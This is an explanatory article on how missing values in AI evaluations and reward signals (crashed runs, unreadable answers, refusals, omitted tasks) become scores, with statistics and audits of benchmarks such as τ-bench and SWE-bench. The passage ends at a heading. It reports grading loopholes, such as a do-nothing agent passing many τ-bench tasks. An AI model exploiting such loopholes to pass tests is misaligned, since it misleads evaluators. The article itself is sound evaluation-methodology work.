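# How missing data gets silently turned into scores in reward models and AI evaluations

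## How a score is made and where evidence can go missing

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and summarizes the results as a number. A reward signal is a similar number that a training algorithm uses to change the system. Both depend on measurements, but sometimes a program crashes, a reply breaks off, or nobody runs the test. This leaves a missing value, meaning that someone expected a score but no valid measurement exists. Software often fills the gap with a default value, frequently 0, which people and training algorithms then treat as a real result.

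### From task to ranking

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks. An evaluation program gives the model a task, and the model outputs text or, if it works as an agent, a series of commands that it runs on a computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt a trial and its complete record a transcript. The program then extracts the answer from the output, for example by taking the last block of code. A grader, which may be a person, a program that runs the code against tests, or a second language model acting as an AI judge, turns the answer into a score. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations compare models. On a pass-or-fail task the score is 1 or 0. The program averages the scores, and a leaderboard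 ranks models by their averages.

Suppose the model solves 60 of the 100 tasks and fails 25, while the other 15 runs crash and leave nothing to grade. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 60/100 = 60%, while dropping them gives 60/85 = 70.6%. A second model that finishes all 100 tasks and solves 65 would rank above the first under the first rule and below it under the second, even though the results are the same.

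Some evaluators leave out tests that end in an error, and others count them as failures. Zed's code editor had test code that silently skipped such tests until Syvokon's change, *eval*, made it count each one as a 0% success. Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, from the manual of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one verdict from an AI judge that the software cannot read. Accuracy is 0.5, because only the first two samples are counted. If the third sample had instead failed while the model was still working, an optional setting would allow the partial work to be graded. If that work were marked wrong, accuracy would be 1/3.

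### Scores that train a model

Two kinds of grader supply most reward signals. A verifier checks an output by rule or by running it. A reward model is a model that gives any response a numerical score, having learned from preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

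P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for response a gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a reward of 0 has no fixed meaning. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a default of 0 is always the worst mark, but among reward model scores it could fall below or above the scores of nearly all real responses.

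Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more likely if their reward is above average and less likely if it is below average. A false reward, such as the zero that software may store when a verifier breaks down, therefore changes how the model behaves.

### The kinds of absence

Evidence can drop out at every step of the chain.

| Kind of absence | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not run | Launching the test | Nobody ran the model on this task or benchmark |
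| Crashed | Producing the output | The network, the test environment or a program failed mid-run |
| Cut off | Producing the output | The run hit a limit on time, steps or length |
| Declined | Producing the output | The model refused or chose not to answer, or a safety filter stopped it |
| Unreadable | Extraction or grading | The program found no answer in the output, or no verdict in the AI judge's reply |
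| Not applicable | Grading | The metric had nothing to act on, such as citation accuracy in a reply without citations |
| Out of support | Grading by a reward model | The input resembled nothing for which the scorer had training labels |
| Unpublished | Averaging and ranking | A score exists, but its owner never released it |

The mix of errors depends on the test. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer's command line, gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, and the remaining errors are mostly refusals and outputs that exceed the length limit. Better hardware would prevent few of these errors.

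Unreadable text can come from the tested model or from the AI judge, and Inspect handles the two cases differently. If the tested model ignores the answer format, the built-in extraction scorers mark it incorrect, since following the format was part of the task. If the judge writes a verdict that the software cannot parse, the sample gets no score, since the judge is part of the measuring instrument. Refusals are harder to classify because they are good evidence of a model's willingness but poor evidence of its skill. Whether a refusal leaves a missing value therefore depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. By default, according to Inspect's *Handling Errors*, the software does not treat a refusal as an error and scores whatever the agent had produced.

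Most kinds of missing data leave some record, even if it is only an error message or an empty cell (which some leaderboards then average as zero). An input outside the support of the reward model's training data leaves no record, because the model returns a number as it would for any other input and no step in the program fails.

### Worst-case bounds

The true score on the 100 tasks is between 60%, if all 15 crashed runs would have failed, and 75%, if all would have passed. These worst-case bounds show how wrong the reported score can be, and they require no assumption about why the runs crashed.

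Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, gives the general form, which he first derived in 1989. The true average of a score y splits into two parts:

E(y) = E(y | observed) · P(observed) + E(y | missing) · P(missing)

An evaluator can estimate every term except E(y | missing). That term must lie between the lowest possible score L and the highest possible score U. Write c for coverage, the share of planned items with a valid score, and ȳ for the average over those items. The bounds are then

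lower = c · ȳ + (1 − c) · L

upper = c · ȳ + (1 − c) · U

In the example, c = 0.85, ȳ = 0.706, L = 0 and U = 1, which gives the same bounds of 60% and 75%. The interval's width is (1 − c)(U − L), so on a pass-or-fail test each percentage point of lost coverage widens the interval by one point. The rival's 65% lies inside the interval, so the 100 runs are not enough to determine which model is better. Generalising beyond these tasks would add sampling error.

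The formula works only if scores have finite limits. Reward model scores usually don't, so a single missing reward leaves the average with no worst-case bound unless someone caps the scale.

When a decision requires a single figure and no assumption seems credible, Manski recommends the midpoint, here 67.5%, because it minimizes the worst-case bias. The midpoint can be off by at most 7.5 points. The 70.6% from dropping the crashes can be off by up to 10.6 points, and the 60% from counting them as failures can be off by up to 15.

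### When dropping items is safe

Dropping the 15 crashed runs gives the same score as replacing each with 0.706, the average of the other 85: (60 + 15 × 0.706)/100 = 70.6%. beam's *Missing data in benchmark scores*, from the manual of a tool for ranking methods on benchmarks, argues that a summary of only the existing runs is not imputation, the practice of replacing missing values with estimates, because it fills nothing in. But as an estimate for all 100 tasks, dropping the crashes is equivalent to filling them in with that average.

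The error from dropping items is

(1 − c) × (average of observed items − true average of missing items)

Averaging only the observed items gives the correct overall score only if the missing items would have had the same average score. In the example, about 10.6 of the 15 crashed runs would have had to succeed. Counting crashes as failures instead assumes that none would have. Manski calls the assumption that missing outcomes follow the same distribution as observed ones untestable, because the data needed to test it are missing.

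Evaluators have an advantage over survey researchers here because they can often rerun the 15 tasks. But rerunning them can also bias the result. According to Inspect, if certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, retries give those inputs extra attempts and perhaps a higher chance of success.

### Rubin's three types of missingness

Whether an assumption is plausible depends on the process that removed the data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore that process, and statisticians now sort missing data into three types on that basis. The names of these types mislead almost everyone at first, and they have confused specialists too. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found inconsistent definitions across the literature and noted that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in the 1976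 paper.

Data are **missing completely at random** when every item has the same chance of going missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings influence its behaviour, describes a similar case in AI evaluation. About 6% of its samples failed. The researchers scanned the error messages and traced over 95% of the failures to problems with outside infrastructure, such as fetching a model's API key. The failures also came in short bursts during which all new runs failed. Most samples therefore probably failed before the model produced any output, in which case its behaviour could not have affected which samples were lost. If the 15 crashes in the example arose this way, 70.6% is an unbiased estimate.

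Data are **missing at random** when the chance of going missing depends only on something the evaluator has recorded, so that it is the same for every item within a recorded group. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which tested language models as graders of school work, warns that such graders are more likely to time out or return malformed output on unusually long or complex student answers. If the chance of a missing result depends only on length, and length was recorded, the evaluator can correct the score. Suppose the 100 programming tasks comprise 50 short ones, of which the model solves 45 and fails 5, and 50 long ones, of which it solves 15, fails 20 and crashes on 15. The success rate is 90% on short tasks and 15/35 = 42.9% on long tasks that finished. Weighting the two groups equally gives 66.4%. Dropping the crashes gives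 60/85 = 70.6%, which overstates the model's success rate by about four points because it removes only long tasks.

Data are **missing not at random**, or informatively missing, when the chance of going missing depends on the unseen value even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, a model that writes runaway code may exhaust the machine's memory, so its worst attempts crash and leave no score. If all 15 crashes are of this sort, the true score is 60%, and dropping them raises it by 10.6 points. Dropping missing results sometimes lowers the score instead, for instance when a length limit cuts off the careful solutions.

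*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports 158 missing scores out of 3,000 planned across eight models. Five models lost none, while Hermes lost 30.4% of its scores and reached the length limit on 32.4% of its responses. The researchers conclude that the scores are not missing at random. Concentration in one model does not establish that alone, because they know which model produced each response. The second mechanism they report is better evidence, because the answers themselves made the measurement unusable. On a question asking for an exchange rate between outcomes, every scorable answer from Claude was exactly zero, which left no variation across outcomes to analyse.

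Sorting a failure by its label is risky for the same reason. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated all three types to test a statistical method for estimating model ability. For the third, they deleted only wrong answers. They listed safety refusals, rate limits and slow connections as missing completely at random. But the situations they wanted to imitate included benchmark items that trigger a model's safety rules, and refusals that depend on an item's content can hardly be missing completely at random.

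### Why the substitution is silent

This reasoning requires the evaluator to know which values are missing, and storing a default value erases that information. If the program writes 0 for each crash, the file for the 100 tasks holds 60 ones and 40 zeros, which could come from 40 real failures or from 40 crashes. Someone who sees only the file and suspects crashes can no longer give bounds of 60% to 75%, because the upper bound rises to 100%.

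*Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) studies this problem in databases. It defines a disguised missing value as an entry that should be empty but holds a legal value, as when a web form has "male" preselected and customers skip the question. The documentation for a widely used medical dataset on diabetes among Pima women lists no missing values, but five of the dataset's seven attributes contain biologically implausible zeros, according to *A Framework to Detect Disguised Missing Data*. A doctor can spot a blood pressure of 0, but a check for odd values won't catch a missing result recorded as 0 on a hard benchmark, where 0 is a common score.

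A validity flag records whether a score is a real measurement, which separates real scores from placeholders for missing data. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents analyse biological data, counts a crashed run as failed but also stores "missing: true" beside it, so anyone with the records can recompute the score under another rule. Every later step has to preserve the flag. Inspect labels wrong answers and absent ones differently, but under its default settings both become 0.0 when it averages repeated attempts at a task. The same averaging can also hide a missing score. If one attempt is correct and another could not be scored, the combined score is 1.0 and the count of unscored samples is zero.

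The damage depends on how many gaps there are and how the scores are used. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, gave 0 to refused, empty and unreadable outputs, then recomputed the results without them. Each of its three tracks kept the same leader. No model had more than 41 such outputs out of 918 (4.5%) on any track. *DAAF* (2026), a system for finding the causes of failures in AI agents, did much worse when zeros filled the gaps. Its detector combines several warning signals, some of which are unavailable for a given run. With the unavailable signals flagged, the detector ranked a failed run above a successful one 73.9% of the time on a balanced set of runs. With zeros instead, the figure was 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing, because a zero means that a check ran and found little wrong. Filling the gaps with the average signal gave 73.9%, the same as flagging them.

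## Unreadable answers and crashed runs

A model can solve a problem and still score zero if the grading program can't find the answer in its reply. Many programs search with a regular expression, a text pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. If nothing matches the pattern, the program has no answer to check and usually records a failure.

This rule can only lower a score. Suppose a share u of a model's replies is unreadable, and a share p of those replies is in fact correct. Then

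recorded score = true score − u · p

If 20% of replies are unreadable and half of those are correct, the model loses 10 points.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to run a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its mathematics test, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 problems at high-school and university level. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its own answer in the same way: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program extracted the answer, converted it into a symbolic expression and compared it with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at every step, including these:

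| Model's answer | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | None | 5 |
| `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | None | 1/9 |
| `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`, in the required sentence | 0 | The whole equation |

In the first two rows, the old program returned "None", so anyone with the logs could have counted these failures. The third error is harder to spot because the program read only part of the equation and stored 0, which looks like an answer the model gave. Even when extraction worked, the comparison could fail because the old code treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

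In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old code with Math-Verify, a more tolerant parser, and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points, but some gained far more. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, which means the old code had marked over half of their correct answers wrong. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models typically put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command the old code could not read. On two algebra subsets a few models gained nearly 90 points.

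The rankings changed too. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics table. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face found the fault because Qwen's scores were far below the ones its developers had published. If a model had no published scores to compare against, its low score would have looked like evidence that it was bad at mathematics.

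### Whether format is part of the task

One defence of strict extraction is Inspect's, that following the format is part of the task. Software that calls a language model has to read the replies, so a correct answer in the wrong form can still break a product. Under strict extraction, the score measures how often a model is both readable and right:

recorded score = share of replies readable × share of readable replies correct

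Suppose one model gives readable replies 90% of the time, and 70% of those are correct. Another gives readable replies 70% of the time, and 90% of those are correct. If unreadable replies count as wrong, both models score 63%, even though the first needs to get better at mathematics and the second may need only a clearer prompt.

The defence is weak for the old leaderboard, since no product needs a model to end its answer with "I hope it is correct". It is much stronger when the prompt states the format and other software will depend on it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) treats formatting as an important ability but argues that it should not affect a score for knowledge, mathematics or reading.

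To measure the size of this effect, they gave 15 tasks to 36 freely downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters, and asked for the answer after the words "Final answer:". They then compared pattern-based scores with a large language model's judgments, which matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time. Their method separates replies where the program found no answer from those where it found one but failed to match it with the reference.

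| Model and task type | Total error (points) | From unreadable replies | From failed matches | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 18 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6 |

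More than 60% of Llama-3 70B's mathematics replies were unreadable, which lowered its score by 29 points. Somewhat under half of those replies must therefore have been correct, so marking them all wrong by default was a very poor estimate. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, but Llama-3 70B was one of the largest in the study.

The program found an answer in nearly every reply from Qwen-3 32B and Gemma-3 27B but rejected some correct answers, often because they were too wordy in the case of Gemma-3 27B. These errors leave no missing data, so counting unreadable replies would not have revealed them. Gemma-3 4B rose six places only because other models lost points.

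A stricter prompt makes replies easier to read, but it can also change how well the model answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. It measured how closely pattern matching agreed with human readers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 97.9 when the prompt fixed the answer format, but 84.3 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and left the format open. Human readers still agreed with each other at 97.0 on the open-format replies, so most of those replies did contain a clear answer. The paper also found that models reason better when they can write freely, so evaluators can't simply impose a fixed format everywhere.

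### Extraction from long reasoning

Answers are also harder to extract from models that reason at length first, because their text may contain several candidate answers. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared five extraction rules on five reasoning models, using MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. They counted a reply as wrong if the rule found no answer.

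The models' ranking depended on the rule used to extract their answers. The strictest rule put Qwen3-8B first, ahead of Qwen3-32B, which is from the same family and has four times as many parameters. A more flexible version of that rule put Qwen3-14B first. In one reply, the strict rule found no answer, while a rule that takes the last single capital letter returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the text of an option.

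Jo and colleagues propose giving the model the question and its own reasoning, followed by the word "Answer:", and using whatever it produces next as its answer. Compared with the best extraction rule for each model, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points and put Qwen3-32B first. They also checked by hand 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, and the new answers matched the human reading far more often. However, they acknowledge that the new answer sometimes differs from one the model had already stated.

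### Language models as extractors

A second language model can also extract the answers. Molfese and colleagues tested two models trained to do this, both called xFinder. The models' agreement with human readers averaged about 95 across all prompts, compared with 92.5 for pattern matching. On step-by-step reasoning it was only about 90, compared with 97 for humans, and Molfese and colleagues warn that the models' errors are systematic.

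Small audits of AI answer extraction tend to find few mistakes. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), human checkers found extraction 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, reports one clear error in 100 extractions, in which the extractor missed that the tested model had revised part of its answer midway. One error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, so an audit of this size can't establish which of two models is better when their scores differ by only a point or two.

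Three other replies in the *LogicSkills* audit contradicted themselves. The human reviewer judged the extractor's reading of each reasonable, but a reply with two answers arguably has no answer to extract. *StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, has a stricter rule. Its program looks for a tagged answer, accepts an untagged letter only if there is exactly one, and otherwise marks the reply both invalid and wrong. The "invalid" mark is a validity flag, although it does not distinguish a muddled reply from a deliberate refusal to choose. An extractor that picks one of two answers does not flag the problem, and its choice may raise or lower the score.

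The size of the helper model also matters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked language models to judge directly whether MMLU replies were correct. A Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was right 50.2% of the time and the 14-billion version 98.6%, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching. Their own grader, which has only 210 million parameters but was trained on about a million labelled replies, was right 98.5% of the time.

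An evaluator can correct the overall score for the scoring program's mistakes if people check a random sample of replies. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* does this with prediction-powered inference, which adds the average human correction in the sample to the automatic score. Suppose a program scores a model at 70% over 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 100 of them, people count 74 correct and the program counts 71. The corrected score is 70 + (74 − 71) = 73%.

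### Random guesses in place of answers

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluation program can also replace an unreadable answer with a randomly chosen option. With k options, each replacement earns an average credit of 1/k, and the expected score becomes

recorded score = true score − u · (p − 1/k)

The score is now too high if fewer than 1/k of the unreadable replies were correct, and too low if more were. Compared with marking them wrong, the rule adds the following credit on average:

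| Unreadable replies | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.75 points | 1.5 points |
| 100% | 25 points | 10 points |

A reasonable argument for replacing unreadable answers with random choices is that they then get the same expected score as blind guesses. A model that guesses blindly among k options is right 1/k of the time, so marking unreadable answers wrong scores them lower than guesses.

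But replacing unreadable answers with random guesses also hides breakdowns. Suppose a formatting fault makes every reply to a four-option test unreadable. Marking them all wrong gives a score of 0%, which is so far below chance that an evaluator will probably look for a bug. Random replacement gives about 25%, which just looks like a weak model's score. It also adds noise. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions with 150 unreadable replies, the random guesses typically move the score by about half a percentage point. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't remove this error.

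Guesses can also enter a score by accident. Jo and colleagues limited replies to 4,096 tokens (word pieces). Between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies ended before the model had finished reasoning, mostly because it had begun to repeat itself. For R1-Llama-8B, a rule that looks for option letters near the end of the text extracted an answer from 92% of these unfinished replies. Only 29% of those answers were correct, slightly more than the 25% expected from blind guessing. For Qwen3-8B, 44% of the extracted answers were correct, so its unfinished reasoning contained some information about the answer.

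### Crashed runs and memory limits

Agents work on a computer during the test, so the computer's limits affect their scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Gian Segato reports that differences in set-up alone can change scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ones, and infrastructure errors were ending as many as 6% of tasks.

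The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. Each Terminal-Bench task has a recommended amount of memory. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount and killed any run that exceeded it, so a brief spike could end an attempt that would have succeeded. The official leaderboard's system allowed such spikes.

Segato then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same model, agent software and tasks. He gives these figures for three of them:

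| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| 3× the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if resources had no effect. Tripling the resources removed almost two-thirds of the errors without significantly changing the score. Segato's explanation is that most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. If so, counting the crashes as failures gives almost the right score, while dropping 5.8% of runs would raise a score of 50% to 53.1%.

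The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. Of the 6-point rise in success, nearly 4 points came between 3× and no limit, which leaves about 2 for the step from 1× to 3×. Errors fell by 3.7 points over that step. If the 2-point gain came only from runs that no longer hit errors, about half of those runs passed, but the results are too noisy to rule out that none did.

Beyond 3×, extra resources did more than prevent crashes. Errors fell by only 1.6 points, so even if every rescued run had passed, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed. More memory let agents use heavier methods. One task requires a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some agents start by installing a large collection of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before they begin the task, which an agent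 can avoid by writing the mathematics from scratch.

As with refusals, whether such a crash is a missing value depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The crash is a real failure if working within limited memory is part of the task, but it is little evidence about the model if the limit was just a feature of one company's computers. Segato recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the run. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, he suggests setting that limit at three times the guaranteed amount. The developers of Terminal-Bench later used his method to choose the resources for version 4.0.

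The effect is smaller on lighter tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points over ten attempts per problem. Ordinary variation between runs can be larger than this gain. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a version of the same benchmark for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single-run score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. A 6-point gap between two single runs would therefore be weak evidence that the hardware affected the score.

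### Time and length limits

Running out of time is often much more common than running out of memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its repaired release, 2.1. More than half of the failed runs on 2.1 had reached the time limit. With some harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), about 68% had.

Longer time limits closed a 20-point gap between the harnesses with GPT 5.4 and shrank a 30-point gap to 5 points with the smaller GPT 5.4 mini. Most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. A benchmark may reasonably reward speed, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether it reflects speed or ability.

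Buchanan and colleagues also suggest checking whether a limit is fair by running a known correct solution under it. If that solution can't finish reliably, an agent's failure on the task isn't evidence of low ability. Their audit found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and 29% of those had problems with resources or the test environment. They raised the limits to give the correct solution and the tests at least 1.5 times what they need.

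Some runs have already succeeded when time runs out. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) examined 81 coding runs cancelled at the time limit and found that 22 had produced a code change that passed the tests, or 2.8% of all 792 runs he graded. In his main comparison, two harnesses differed by only 1.25 points on each of two models, so the rule for cancelled runs could easily have decided which harness looked better. If a benchmark does not require the agent to finish on time, evaluators can grade the work a cancelled run leaves behind instead of assuming its outcome.

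Output length limits affect some models much more than others. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its output limit, and the benchmark's developers note that they had not enabled a setting that allows longer outputs. Cutting off a model's output can also produce a false reward in training.

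### Rerunning or counting as failed

An evaluator can also repeat a crashed run instead of dropping it or counting it as failed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, does not score a run interrupted by an infrastructure fault, but continues it or replaces it with a new one. Running out of memory or time still counts as the agent's failure. The benchmark needed 768 scored runs for eight agents, and another 349 runs ended without a score because of errors. In 215 of those, the connection to the model's provider failed.

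*SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can continue from what another agent left behind, follows a similar policy but handles verifier failures separately. If the verifier fails after the agent has finished, the evaluators rerun it on the saved files where possible. Rerunning only the verifier is better than repeating the whole attempt because it leaves the agent's work unchanged.

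Retries can bias a score downwards as well as upwards. Suppose each call to the model's provider has a 0.05% chance of a fatal error, so a run with 50 calls crashes 2.5% of the time and a run with 1,000 calls crashes 39% of the time. An agent uses a 50-call method in half of its attempts and succeeds in 40% of them, and uses a 1,000-call method in the other half and succeeds in 80%. Its true success rate is 60%. If the evaluator restarts every crashed run from the beginning until one finishes, the expected score is 55.3%, because crashes remove more of the long attempts. Continuing an interrupted run from the point where it stopped avoids this bias.

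*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), by contrast, includes every run in the total, even those that ended in an error, and lists the errors so readers can judge their effect. On Terminal-Bench 1.1, the tests timed out on the same five tasks for both systems. These timeouts don't change the recorded difference between the systems, but the true difference could be up to five tasks larger or smaller, since one system might have solved all five and the other none.

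### Tasks left out of the score

Evaluators sometimes omit a task because it doesn't work on their computers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported that GPT‑5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that human developers had checked, but the score covered only 477 of them.

OpenAI worded its reason for omitting the tasks in two slightly different ways. Next to a chart, it wrote that their "solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". Under the full table of results, it wrote that the tasks "could not run" there. The more natural reading is that the reference solutions failed, which would have nothing to do with GPT-5's ability. If OpenAI instead left out tasks on which GPT-5's own solutions passed only sometimes, that would remove difficult tasks and raise the score. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name, so others can check them.

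A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means GPT-5 solved about 357. If it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 357/500 = 71.4%. If it had solved them all, its score would be 380/500 = 76.0%. OpenAI's comparison with its earlier model o3 holds in either case. With the same tasks omitted, o3 scored 69.1%, so it could have scored at most 70.5% on the full benchmark, which is below GPT-5's minimum of 71.4%.

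The bounds describe an extreme case. For the omission to change GPT-5's score by even one point, its success rate on the 23 tasks would have to differ from its rate on the others by about 22 points. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, offers some evidence on how likely such a gap is. Epoch runs its own evaluations and leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks for similar reasons, such as tests that need a network connection. When Epoch recalculated GPT-5 Mini's published score on all 500 tasks without those 16, it fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. These figures imply that the model had solved about 10 of the 16, close to its success rate on the rest. Epoch also found that 11 of the 16 had each been solved by at least one run on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

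Epoch estimates that its own omissions could change the score by at most 3.2 points and expects the real effect to be far smaller. It chose its 16 omitted tasks separately from OpenAI's 23 and made the calculation for a smaller model, so its estimate supports OpenAI's figure only by analogy. However, Epoch compared omitted and included tasks directly, which evaluators can seldom do. Other developers have repaired the tasks. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models.

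Faulty tests were a much bigger problem for this benchmark than omitted tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 4.6% missing from GPT-5's score. Many of the faulty tests reject correct solutions, so valid answers count as failures, just as they do when a program can't read them. OpenAI also found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, which raises scores.

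OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

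## Empty answers, refusals and inaction

A run can also finish without error but leave nothing to grade, because the model returned an empty reply, refused or took no action. The score then depends on the grader's rule. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) submitted an empty code patch for each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all 138 failed. ETH SRI, a research group in Zurich, gave coding agents code that had already been fixed, some of it from the same benchmark, and counted any meaningful change as a failure, so an empty patch would always pass. GLM-5 and the Claude models left the code alone about half the time, while most other models did so less than 30% of the time.

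Both rules are reasonable because the evaluators knew whether the code needed changing. Either would be much harder to defend if an empty result could come from good judgment or from no attempt at all.

### Doing nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, describe 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy and can read or change a database. Grading works as follows:

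1. The agent talks to the customer and uses its tools until the conversation ends.
2. The grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution's actions, which produces the target database.
3. The grader compares the agent's final database with the target. If they are identical, r_action = 1, and otherwise 0.
4. The grader searches the agent's messages for any required text, such as a refund amount. If nothing is missing, r_output = 1, and otherwise 0.

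reward = r_action × r_output

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and declines. The reference solution changes nothing, so the target is the starting database. If the task also requires no text, step 4 has nothing to search for and passes automatically, so an agent that quits immediately earns 1 × 1 = 1.

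*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' tests. The do-nothing agent also appears perfectly reliable on τ-bench's pass^k measure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Its score is the same for any k, whereas GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight.

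These tasks do test restraint, since the correct outcome is an unchanged database and an agent that grants a forbidden refund fails. But an agent that does nothing, without even reading the request, also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes by default.

Two agents can get the same overall score even when one is far better at the tasks that require a change. Suppose 19 of 50 tasks require no change. One agent passes all 19 but only 6 of the other 31, and a second passes 9 of the 19 and 16 of the 31. Both score 50%, but the first passes 19% of the tasks that require a change and the second passes 52%.

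UIUC Kang Lab announced a patch in the audit's code repository, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring 38%. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, made separate repairs, and its *τ-Bench* lists more than 75 task fixes in the third version, τ³-bench, such as removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying instructions. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the new version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

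The fault remained after these repairs. Zhang and colleagues audited 146 of the benchmark's airline and banking tasks, including banking tasks that were first added in τ³-bench. The reference solution changes nothing on 24 of the airline tasks, and on 23 of those the grader checks only that nothing changed, so an empty run gets full marks. If the airline set still has 50 tasks, an agent that does nothing would now score 46% on it.

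### When the grader never runs

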